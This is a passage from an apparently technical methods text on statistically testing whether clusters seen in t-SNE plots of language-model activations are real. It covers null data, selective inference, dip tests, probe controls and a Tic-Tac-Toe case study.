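The comparison is only fair if the analyst selects clusters in the same way in the real and null layouts. If the 0.86 belongs to the best of eight clusters, the analyst has to compare it with the best cluster in each null layout, not with an average one. When a null layout forms a single blob, the clustering rule may put all its points in one cluster, which then reappears in full in every half-sample and scores 1. To exclude such clusters, the analyst can decide beforehand to ignore any cluster with more than half of the points, in both the real and null data.

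### What different null data keep

Different null data test different claims:

| Null data | What they keep | What a low p-value is evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate shuffled separately across rows | The distribution of every coordinate | The coordinates are independent of each other |
| Draws from one Gaussian | The mean and covariance of the table | The rows are independent draws from one Gaussian |
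| Random prompt means plus token noise | The covariance, and the likeness of tokens in the same prompt | The prompts are draws from one Gaussian |
| Activations from a network with random weights | The texts and the architecture | The clusters would appear without training |

Shuffling removes all correlation between coordinates, along with any clusters that depend on it. But coordinates can be strongly correlated even when there are no clusters, for example if the activations vary along one smooth scale, and that correlation alone can produce a low p-value.

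The result also depends on whether the analyst shuffles before or after PCA. Suppose the two groups constructed earlier, with centres 10 apart in 768 dimensions, differ equally in every coordinate. They then differ by only 0.36 standard deviations in each coordinate, so shuffling the raw coordinates erases the groups. After PCA, however, the first component contains nearly all of the difference, and shuffling its values still leaves half of them around 5 and half around −5. The null table then contains the same two groups, so the analyst would probably dismiss the groups in the original data.

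The Gaussian null comes from SigClust, a test for clusters in tables with many columns and few rows. SigClust defines a single cluster as data from one multivariate Gaussian (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2013, *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding*). It uses k-means to divide the table into two groups and computes the cluster index, the variation within the groups divided by the total variation. It then simulates many tables from a Gaussian with the estimated variances, splits each in two, and checks how often their index is as low as the observed one. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023) calls the simulated values a parametric bootstrap sample, since they come from a fitted distribution and not from the observed rows.

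Even a single Gaussian has an index below 1, because cutting any cloud of points in half reduces the variation within the pieces. If $\lambda_1$ is the variance along its longest direction, the best cut gives an index of

$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

In the 768-dimensional example, the variance along the line between the centres is 26 and the total is 793. A single Gaussian with those variances has an index of 0.979, while the two real groups have an index of 768/793, or 0.968. The difference is small, but with 2,000 rows it is more than ten times the chance variation. SigClust could therefore detect these groups despite their low silhouette score.

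The test depends on accurate estimates of the variances. Huang and colleagues found that the original SigClust could give far too many false positives when one direction had a much larger variance than the rest. It raised every small variance to the level of the background noise, which made the total variance too large and the simulated Gaussian too close to spherical. They correct this by estimating the large variances differently. Activation tables may well have such a direction, especially if they include the first token of each text, whose norm is enormous.

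A low p-value against the Gaussian null also does not necessarily mean that the data contain separate groups. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that uniform or heavy-tailed data may not count as one cluster under their definition. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) proposes comparing the data with a single-peaked distribution that need not be Gaussian.

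The choice of null can reverse a conclusion, as happened in a study of khipus, the knotted cords on which the Inka kept records. Contreras (2026), in *Structural Pattern Mining in Inka Khipus*, described 619 khipus by 27 features each, laid them out with UMAP, and found three clusters with a silhouette score of 0.817 in the layout. None of 1,000 Gaussian null tables scored as high in the same pipeline, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. With 1,000 tables of shuffled features, the p-value was 0.159. Contreras attributes the difference to the many zeros in the data, some of which stand for unrecorded values, because shuffling keeps those zeros while a Gaussian smooths them away.

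The clusters turned out to reflect how completely cataloguers had recorded the direction of the cords' twist, and Contreras withdrew her interpretation of them as types of khipu. A t-SNE plot of sparse autoencoder features can mislead in the same way, because most features are zero for most tokens.

### When prompt identity looks like a discovery

Shuffling coordinates and sampling from a single Gaussian both fail to preserve the correlation between tokens from the same prompt. In a constructed example, 100 prompts supply 20 tokens each in 768 dimensions, every coordinate has a variance of 1, and tokens from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. The prompt means come from a single Gaussian, so the prompts do not form categories. Squared distances average 768 within a prompt and 1,536 between prompts, so t-SNE will draw a clump for almost every prompt.

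In the null tables, nearly all pairs of rows are about 1,536 apart, and hardly any are near 768. These tables have no clumps that could reappear in half-samples, so probably none of the 99 will match the real table, and the p-value will be 0.01. This result correctly rules out independent rows, but it reflects only the similarity of tokens from the same prompt and is not evidence of learned categories.

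Null data that keep this likeness solve the problem. Let $a_q$ be the average activation of prompt $q$, $\bar a$ the average of these over all $k$ prompts, and $g_{pq}$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The analyst creates a mean for each artificial prompt $p$:

$$a_p^{*}=\bar a+\frac{1}{\sqrt{k-1}}\sum_{q=1}^{k}g_{pq}\,(a_q-\bar a)$$

The analyst draws simulated prompt means from a single Gaussian with the same covariance as the observed means. The analyst then adds to each one the token noise of a randomly chosen real prompt, which is that prompt's 20 activations minus their average. Keeping the 20 in their original order preserves any dependence between neighbouring tokens. The null tables now contain about 100 clumps too, so a cluster made of one prompt no longer stands out, though a cluster that repeatedly brings together tokens from ten prompts still can.

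When each text has only one row, this null is the same as the single Gaussian, but the analyst can build in other known groupings. For BERT's ditransitive sentences, the analyst could centre one Gaussian on the average of the British sentences and another on the average of the American ones. If tables drawn from these Gaussians split as reliably as the real table, the difference between the two corpora is enough to explain the split, without a difference between verbs of giving and verbs of telling.

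### EMBEDR and scDEED

Two programs from single-cell biology use null data to judge every point in a layout. Johnson, Kath and Mani (2022), in *EMBEDR*, introduced the first, which works in three steps:

1. Run t-SNE on the data several times (25 times for most of their datasets). For every cell, compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its affinities in the data and its similarities in the layout. A low value means that t-SNE preserved the cell's neighbourhood well.
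2. Build null tables by drawing new values for each gene, with replacement, from the observed values of that gene and independently of the other genes. Run t-SNE on these tables too.
3. For every cell, compute the share of null divergences that are at least as low as its own, and average this over the runs.

Each cell gets a p-value. A value of 0.01 means only 1% of points in the null layouts kept their neighbourhoods as well as that cell did. Johnson and colleagues needed null layouts because t-SNE and UMAP plots can show clusters even when made from the null tables.

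EMBEDR chooses a perplexity by repeating the test over a wide range and selecting the setting with the lowest p-values. For 4,771 bone marrow cells, the best perplexity was 1,000, while t-SNE represented many cells poorly at the usual default of 30. The best setting varied by cell type. With about 150 effective neighbours, t-SNE preserved the neighbourhoods of more than 80% of macrophages better than it did for noise, but with about 1,200 this was true of none of them. The larger number worked better for B cells.

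Xia, Lee and Li (2024) take a similar approach in *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings*. Their program, scDEED, first shuffles each gene's values across cells. It applies PCA to the real and shuffled tables if the original analysis used PCA, then lays out both tables with t-SNE. For each cell, it makes two lists of distances in the layout, one to the cell's nearest neighbours in the data and the other to its nearest neighbours in the layout. Each list covers half of all cells, ordered from nearest neighbour to farthest. The correlation between the two lists is the cell's reliability score.

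The scores from the shuffled table form the null distribution. scDEED labels a real cell dubious if its score is in the lowest 5% of that distribution and trustworthy if it is in the highest 5%. It then picks either the perplexity with the fewest dubious cells or the "elbow", the perplexity after which further increases barely reduce the number of dubious cells.

Xia and colleagues tried this on 24,985 cells from Hydra, a small freshwater animal. At the original perplexity of 40, t-SNE falsely split one type of neuron into two clusters, and scDEED correctly marked one of them as dubious. The two clusters had almost indistinguishable gene activity, and they merged at a perplexity of 230, which gave the fewest dubious cells.

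scDEED and EMBEDR often select different perplexities. On the bone marrow data, scDEED selected 100 and EMBEDR selected 1,000. Xia and colleagues object that EMBEDR relies on t-SNE's loss, which tends to fall as the perplexity rises. Comparing real and null layouts at the same perplexity should partly correct for this, but EMBEDR still tended to select the highest value in their 20 simulated datasets.

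Liu and colleagues compared scDEED and EMBEDR with their own singularity score. scDEED has two rules for choosing a perplexity, one using the number of dubious cells and the other an elbow. On the mouse stem cells, the elbow was at a perplexity of 3, which fragments the plot, and the number of dubious cells gave no unique answer. EMBEDR stopped with errors, possibly because the dataset was too small. On data from mouse brains, EMBEDR and scDEED's dubious-cell rule both gave 145, but the elbow gave 10, the same fragmented setting that DynamicViz had given. The rule used to choose a perplexity from scDEED's scores can therefore matter as much as the null data.

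Neither program tests whether clusters exist. If the activations lay evenly on a flat sheet running diagonally through hundreds of coordinates, t-SNE could draw the sheet well, but shuffling would spread the points over hundreds of dimensions, which no two-dimensional plot can represent. Every point could then get an excellent p-value even though the sheet has no clusters. Tokens in single-prompt clumps would also score well, because tokens from the same prompt stay neighbours in the layout, while shuffling leaves no such related groups in the table. Liu and colleagues found that, on the Swiss roll that t-SNE split in two, both programs rated most points unreliable but did not locate the split.

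### Networks with random weights

The analyst can also generate null data by replacing the model's trained weights with random ones and running the same texts through it. The analyst then repeats the whole analysis on these activations. If clusters are equally stable in the new layouts, learning is not needed to explain them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to linear probes. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper compares each trained model with 100 randomised versions of it. At every layer of BERT, probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random models. Probes for parts of speech did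 better on the trained model than on the random ones only in the middle layers.

In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The versions of the model with random layers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. Those embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The trained model did clearly better than that by its final layers. Much of the geographic information that a probe finds was therefore present before the first layer, but the later layers added to it.

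In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem for sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and asked a language model to explain the features. In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for random models as for trained ones. But features from random models mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

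*SAEBench* (2025) found a clearer advantage for the trained model over the random one on most of its measures. It also warns that such comparisons can mislead because the two models have different baselines. Probes on the activations themselves were 94% accurate for the trained model and 84% for the random one.

A random network is a debatable null for clusters because, as Heap and colleagues point out, it can preserve or amplify structure in its inputs. If texts about football share many words, their activations may form real groups even in a random network. Finding a similar cluster in a random network therefore doesn't show that the cluster is an artefact of t-SNE, or that the trained model lacks the category. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, since much of the information about them is already in the token embeddings and survives random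 layers.

The method of randomising also affects the result. Heap and colleagues compared Pythia's initial weights with new random weights whose mean and variance matched those of the trained weights. The new weights gave results closer to the trained model's, perhaps because the size of the weights matters. Neither set of weights is clearly the right reference.

Finding more stable clusters in a trained model than in a random network can also be misleading when each prompt supplies many tokens. In Cagnetta and Acevedo's small untrained model, tokens from the same text were only slightly alike. If a trained model makes them much more alike, its single-prompt clumps will be more stable than the random network's, whether or not it has learned any categories.

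*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests nulls that take less computation, including random rotations of the activations. Rotations are useless for t-SNE because they leave every distance unchanged and so reproduce the same layout. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the layout either, but it can test whether a colouring matches the clusters better than chance. The analyst should shuffle labels between whole prompts, because shuffling them between single tokens makes almost any property of a prompt look significant.

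### Choosing among many plots

The dead salmon seemed to show emotions because researchers tested many places in its brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* deliberately repeats this mistake with a randomly initialised BERT. The paper tests whether the principal components at each layer correlate with the sentiment of 300 film reviews, and some of the correlations are significant at the usual 5% threshold.

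An analyst who plots activations has just as many chances to find a false positive. For example, 12 layers, three perplexities and four colourings make 144 plots. If none contains a real effect, about seven will still have a p-value below 0.05. If the plots were independent, the chance of at least one such p-value would be 99.9%. Plots of the same texts are not independent, so the true chance is lower, but it is probably still far above 5%.

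The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 144 plots, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00035, and a Monte Carlo p-value that small requires at least 2,879 null datasets. Repeating the whole search on each null dataset requires less computation. For each one, the analyst records the best result among its 144 plots, then compares the best real result with these null results. With this method, 99 null datasets are again enough for a p-value of 0.01.

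For this to work, the null data must preserve the similarity between layers. With artificial prompts, the analyst can use the same random numbers $g_{pq}$ and take token noise from the same real prompts at every layer. Scores may be higher at some perplexities than at others, even without clusters, so the analyst should first rank each score against the null scores for the same layer and perplexity.

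Contreras's study of khipus shows how to treat a single low p-value. She ran eight tests against shuffled data, scoring the clusters in both the layout and the original features for four versions of the dataset, each with more doubtful records removed than the last. Only one test gave a p-value below 0.05, and at 0.009 it would not meet the Bonferroni threshold of 0.006. The p-value rose to 0.926 when she removed 37 records uploaded from one account. She treats the result as a feature of those records, not of khipus in general.

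The split in BERT's ditransitive cluster was also found by searching through many clusters. This version of BERT has 12 layers, and Liu and Wu plotted four constructions, so 48 clusters could have split. If each had a 5% chance of appearing to split, we would expect two or three to do so. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so seeing the split in three consecutive layers is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

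*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work is meant to suggest hypotheses. An analyst with enough prompts can explore with half of them and test on the other half. She can look at all 144 plots for the first half, write down which kinds of text should group together at which layer and perplexity, and run one test of that prediction on the second. With the real table, 99 null tables and 20 half-samples per table, that test takes 2,000 runs of t-SNE. Repeating the full search on every null table would take 72,000 runs, even though recolouring a plot doesn't require a new run.

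## Testing a cluster outside the plot

An analyst who explores one half of the prompts and saves the other half still has to choose a test. The obvious test, comparing the average activations of the two clusters, fails even on the saved half, because the analyst sorts points into groups by position and then checks whether the groups have different positions.

### Why testing the plotted groups is circular

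In a constructed example, 200 values come from a single Gaussian with a variance of 1, and the analyst splits them at the middle. The halves average about −0.80 and 0.80, each with a standard deviation of about 0.60. A t-test divides the difference between the averages by its standard error, $0.60\sqrt{2/100}$, which gives about 19, and anything above 2 usually counts as significant. The test assumes that someone fixed the groups before seeing the data, but here the split guarantees a difference even though the Gaussian has no groups.

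In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 2,000 datasets, each with 100 points from a single Gaussian. They divided the points in each dataset into three clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar groups. The standard test for a difference in means between clusters gave p-values that were far too small. Chen and Witten (2022) report the same problem for k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*. In simulations by Chen and Gao (2026), in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance*, the standard test gave a false positive in 85% to 100% of datasets.

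The same thing happens with real measurements. In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) divided female penguins of a single species into three clusters and compared each pair on four body measurements. The t-test found significant differences in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

Splitting the data does not fix this if the analyst assigns the new points to the old clusters. Gao and colleagues clustered one half, labelled each point in the other half according to its three nearest neighbours in the first, and tested only the second half. The p-values were still far too small. In the example with 200 values, dividing 200 new values at the same cut would again give a t-statistic of about 19.

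### P-values that allow for the clustering

Selective inference corrects the p-value for the way the analyst chose the groups. Gao and colleagues start from the probability

$$\mathbb{P}\left(\lVert\bar X_1-\bar X_2\rVert\ \ge\ \lVert\bar x_1-\bar x_2\rVert\ \middle|\ \text{clustering } X \text{ returns the observed clusters}\right)$$

where $\bar x_1$ and $\bar x_2$ are the observed cluster means, $X$ is a random dataset in which the true means are equal, and $\bar X_1$ and $\bar X_2$ are its means over the same rows. It compares the observed difference only with datasets that would have led to the same clusters. To make it computable, they hold everything fixed except the distance between the two clusters. They slide the clusters together or apart and record the distances at which the algorithm still finds them. In one of their examples, the clusters were 4 apart and the algorithm found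 them at any distance of at least 2.8, so the p-value compares 4 only with distances above 2.8.

This method is hard to apply to activations. It assumes independent Gaussian rows with a known covariance. Chen and Gao remove the need to know the covariance, but the two clusters must then contain at least two more points than there are dimensions, or 4,098 points for activations with 4,096 coordinates. Reducing the table to 50 principal components lowers the minimum to 52, but the reduced rows are no longer independent unless the analyst fits the components on other prompts. *Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (2023) extends the approach to dependent rows, such as those for tokens from one prompt. If the clusters come from a t-SNE layout, the analyst would also have to re-run t-SNE on every simulated dataset.

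*Selective Inference for Deep Clustering in Latent Spaces* (Mizui, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for clusters found inside a neural network that was not trained on the data being tested. But the test looks for differences in the network's inputs and assumes that these inputs are Gaussian with a known covariance, which is not true of text.

Even if a p-value of this kind were perfect, a low value would not show that there is a gap between the clusters. In these models, every row can have its own true mean, so when activations vary smoothly along a scale, the difference between its two ends counts as real.

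### Splitting by prompt and projecting

The analyst can look for the gap directly, without assigning any new point to a cluster:

1. Split the prompts into two halves, keeping all tokens of a prompt, and all near-copies of it, on the same side.
2. Make the t-SNE plot from the first half only, and list the members of the two clusters.
3. Average the original activations of each cluster to get centres $a$ and $b$, and fix the direction $w=(b-a)/\lVert b-a\rVert$.
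4. Compute the projection $s_i=w\cdot x_i$ for every activation $x_i$ in the second half.
5. Test whether the values $s_i$ have a gap.

*Extension of the Dip-test Repertoire* (2023) describes clustering methods that also project points onto a line and test the result. Using separate rows to choose the line and to run the test matters because activations have so many dimensions. Suppose an analyst takes 1,000 rows from a single Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in every direction, and divides them in half at random. The squared distance between the two averages is about 4,096 × (1/500 + 1/500), or 16.4, so the averages are about 4 standard deviations apart. If the analyst projects the same rows onto the line between the averages, a clear gap appears between the two random halves. New rows projected onto that line form a single peak.

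Real groups stay separated when we project new rows onto the direction between the group averages. For example, suppose we find this direction using 500 rows from each of the earlier Gaussian groups, which have centres 10 apart in 768 dimensions. Chance errors in the averages tilt the direction slightly, but new rows still form two groups about 9.8 standard deviations apart.

For the last step, Hartigan's dip test measures how far a set of values is from having a single peak. If $F(x)$ is the share of values at or below $x$, the dip is

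$$\mathrm{dip}(F)=\min_{G\in\mathcal{U}}\ \sup_x\,\lvert F(x)-G(x)\rvert$$

where $\mathcal{U}$ contains every distribution with one peak. The dip is 0 if $F$ has one peak, and it reaches 0.25 for two tight groups of equal size. The p-value is the probability that a sample of the same size from a uniform distribution has a dip at least as large. *Deep Clustering Evaluation* (2024) explains that, in large samples, the uniform is the single-peaked distribution that is hardest to tell from one with several peaks. False alarms are therefore rare. In the penguin comparisons where the t-test found nine differences, Hivert and colleagues found none with the dip test.

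If the plot contains other clusters, the analyst needs to decide which new points to project. Selecting them by a label known in advance, such as "ditransitive", is safest. Selecting points by their distance from the line through the centres, regardless of their position along it, is better than keeping only the points close to either centre, which would create a gap by removing everything between them.

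### What the projection can miss

The dip test needs a fairly wide gap between clusters. When two equal Gaussians have centres 3 standard deviations apart, the density halfway between them is still 64% of the peak density. In simulations by Hivert and colleagues, the dip test outperformed their selective tests mainly at about that separation or wider. When they tested all three penguin species, one measurement at a time, the dip test found only 2 significant differences, compared with 11 for the t-test.

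Small samples make this worse. Suppose BERT's 200 ditransitive sentences formed two equal groups, again with a variance of 1 in each of 768 directions, and with centres 4 standard deviations apart. If we estimate the centres from half of the sentences, we have only 50 per group, and the errors tilt the line between the centres so much that the groups in the other half appear only 2.3 standard deviations apart along it. The valley between the peaks is then about 7% deep, which is too shallow to detect with 100 sentences. Fitting a few leading components to the first half and working within them would reduce the error, as long as those components contain the difference between the groups.

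Projecting activations onto the line between two clusters' centres can also hide a gap between the clusters. If activations vary greatly in a direction that contributes slightly to the difference between the centres, this variation can fill the gap. The Fisher discriminant direction gives less weight to such directions, but estimating it requires many points or few dimensions. No line through the centres helps if one cluster surrounds another, because their centres coincide.

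The dip test can miss rare categories. A cluster with 1% of the points can raise the dip statistic to at most 0.005, which is less than the typical value for a uniform sample of 1,000 points. An analyst should therefore compare a rare cluster with a similar number of points from its neighbour.

Tokens from the same prompt can make the test pass too easily, since 20 similar tokens form their own bump. Averaging them into one value per prompt avoids this, as does comparing the dip with dips from null data that preserve the similarity among tokens from the same prompt. Testing many lines requires a Bonferroni correction, just as testing many plots does. *Feature Selection For High-Dimensional Clustering* (2014) tests every coordinate and divides the threshold by the number of points as well as the number of coordinates. With 1,000 points and 768 coordinates, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about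 0.00000007. An analyst who chooses a single line beforehand can keep the threshold at 0.05.

Even a real gap may reflect a different distinction from the one the analyst named. If the ditransitive sentences passed the test, the next step would be to repeat the projection separately within the British and the American sentences.

### Labels that a probe can read

Researchers often support a plot with a linear probe, but a probe can succeed when the data have no clusters. If activations lie evenly along a line and the label is "right half", a probe is correct everywhere except perhaps at the boundary, even though the data have no gap. Neighbour-based measures have the same limitation. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) uses precision, the share of a point's t-SNE affinity that goes to points with the same label. This helps show whether an expected cluster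 is missing from the affinities or was lost in the layout. But for 2,000 points along that line, each giving equal weight to its 90 nearest neighbours, average precision is about 0.99.

A probe's accuracy on its own training data means even less. If 2,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions are in general position, meaning that none is a combination of the others, then for any labels $y_i=\pm1$ there is a direction $w$ with

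$$w\cdot x_i=y_i\quad\text{for every } i$$

This system has 2,000 equations and 4,096 unknowns, so it has a solution even if the labels are random. Liu and Wu's table of 800 sentences and 768 dimensions has slightly too few dimensions to guarantee a solution, but a probe could still separate almost any two-way labelling of such a table in training. Therefore, only accuracy on held-out data is informative.

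The held-out data must consist of whole prompts. Suppose each of 100 prompts gets a random label and supplies 20 similar tokens. If the analyst holds out tokens at random, the probe can predict the meaningless labels almost perfectly, because the training data will include similar tokens from the same prompts.

Control labels can show whether a probe could score well by memorising words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word type a fixed random label, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective.

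The control labels should preserve any pattern, such as position, that the probe could use. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles labels between whole sequences, keeping each sequence's labels in order. Control probes stayed at the accuracy that position alone allows (0.50 for one task), while the real probes scored at least 0.94. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the model's reasoning, so one control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by 0.26 to 0.28 on average, so they were detecting more than position. High selectivity rules out memorisation, but activations that vary smoothly, without forming separate clusters, would also pass this test.

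### Tic-Tac-Toe boards in a t-SNE plot

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) combine plots, probes and interventions on the same models. They used reinforcement learning to train three small language models to play Tic-Tac-Toe and examined how the activations changed. Their most detailed results come from layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Nagar and Tan ran t-SNE on reconstructed activations, not the originals. They passed each board's activation through a sparse autoencoder and rebuilt it from only the features in a chosen group. Because a sparse feature is either off or on, this reconstruction can turn a gradual change into a jump before t-SNE runs.

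They coloured the boards by properties such as whose turn it is and the stage of the game (early, middle or late). For each property they computed an F-statistic along the main axis of the layout, which compares the variation between classes with the variation within them. It can be converted into the share of the axis's variance that the classes explain:

$$\eta^2=\frac{F\,d_1}{F\,d_1+d_2}$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the degrees of freedom, the number of classes minus one and the number of boards minus the number of classes.

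| Property | F before training | F after training | Variance explained before | Variance explained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn | 5,285 | 316 | 49% | 5% |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 | 9% | 46% |

The two largest F values have nominal p-values below $10^{-300}$. Nagar and Tan do not rely on these p-values, because with this many boards every F in their tables is significant. They also computed two measures of association from clusters in the same layout, and call all three statistics "consistency checks rather than independent evidence".

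The circularity described above does not affect turn and stage, which the rules of the game define, but it does affect a third property that Nagar and Tan call line purity. They found it by searching the clusters for boards with matching rows, columns or diagonals, and then computed F for it on the same boards.

F can also be large without a gap between the stages. If boards were spread evenly along the axis and the analyst cut them into three equal stages, the stages would explain 8/9 of the variance. F would be about 21,900, far above any value in the paper, even though the data had no clusters.

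F also can't be compared directly between properties with different numbers of classes. The boards fall into 765 symmetry groups, each made up of boards that are rotations or reflections of each other. The F for symmetry after training is only 12, but with 764 and 4,713 degrees of freedom, this means that the groups explain about 66% of the variance, more than the stage does. Nagar and Tan treat symmetry as noise because of the low F. Much of the 66% is automatic, since boards in a group have the same number of pieces and therefore the same turn and stage. Their separate test, which compares symmetric pairs with unrelated boards at the same stage, is a better measure.

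### A table with every legal position

The degrees of freedom for turn are 1 and 5,476, which implies 5,478 boards. A direct count confirms that these are all the positions that can occur. X moves first and the players alternate, so the number of pieces fixes how many belong to each. Play stops at three in a row, which rules out some arrangements. For example, a board with six pieces cannot contain a line of X's, because the game would have ended before O placed the sixth piece.

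| Pieces on the board | Arrangements | Impossible | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 1,090 | 0 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 1,260 | 0 | 1,260 |
| 6 | 1,680 | 160 | 1,520 |
| 7 | 1,260 | 120 | 1,140 |
| 8 | 630 | 240 | 390 |
| 9 | 126 | 48 | 78 |
| Total | 6,046 | 568 | 5,478 |

Nagar and Tan list 6 symmetry groups of size 1, 6 of size 2, 141 of size 4 and 612 of size 8, which also add up to 5,478 boards.

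A p-value from an F-test normally describes how often a random sample would show such a difference if the population had none. Here the table contains every board, so it is the whole population, and the difference between the class averages has no sampling error for this model and prompt wording. The variance formula for half-samples also gives zero when the subsample is the whole table. Bootstrapping the boards would simulate collecting new data, which is impossible here.

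Other things can still vary, including t-SNE's starting positions, the wording of the prompt and the random seed used in training. A claim about what reinforcement learning does to models depends mostly on the training seed, which Nagar and Tan did not vary. Half-samples of boards can still show whether the layout depends on a few influential points, but their spread is not a margin of error.

Tests on held-out boards need to account for symmetry. When Nagar and Tan held out a tenth of the boards at random, all 549 test boards had a rotated or reflected sibling in the training set. Siblings always have the same turn, stage and strategic situation (such as a forced block), so a model or probe could use one to answer for another. Nagar and Tan therefore also trained models with whole symmetry groups held out. But their probes use five-fold cross-validation balanced by label, which does not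 keep siblings together. For a board with seven siblings, the chance that none is in the training folds is about 1 in 78,000. Holding out whole groups would fix this, and a permutation test should also move labels between whole groups of equal size.

The leak may be small in practice. The best model chose corresponding moves on only about 57% of symmetric pairs, so it does not treat siblings as the same position.

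### What the probes and interventions add

The probes use the original activations, without the autoencoder or t-SNE. Nagar and Tan score them by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance level. The AUC for turn and stage was 1.000 both before and after training, and the AUC for strategic situations was 0.686 before and 0.684 after. The F for turn fell 17-fold even though the probes still identified the turn perfectly, so the plot reflected how prominent the information was, not whether it was present.

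The original activations only partly support the pattern in the plots. Along their first principal component, the share of variance explained by turn fell from 0.151 to 0.062, while the share explained by stage stayed near 0.20. Stage therefore explained more variance than turn from the beginning, and the growth seen in the t-SNE plot does not appear on this measure.

Probes can't show whether the model uses the information they detect. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and check whether the output changes to match. Nagar and Tan used 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. Patching at layer 25 of 28 made the model play the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 with activations from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no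 effect. Adding multiples of the turn direction in the middle layers never made the model play for the other side either. The prominent axis in the plot is therefore a poor guide to where the model chooses its move. But a failed intervention on one direction doesn't prove that the model ignores the information, since it could also read it elsewhere. *Refit the Probe* also argues that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs it.

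None of this shows whether the boards form clusters. Patching replaces one whole activation with another, which would work equally well if the boards lay on a continuum. The split-and-project test would be more direct. An analyst could use half of the symmetry groups to find the direction from early to late boards, project the other boards onto it, and compare the values by number of pieces. If the step from three pieces to four is no larger than the step from four to five, the three stages are just the researchers' divisions of a gradual scale. A dip test alone could mislead, because each number of pieces might form its own peak.
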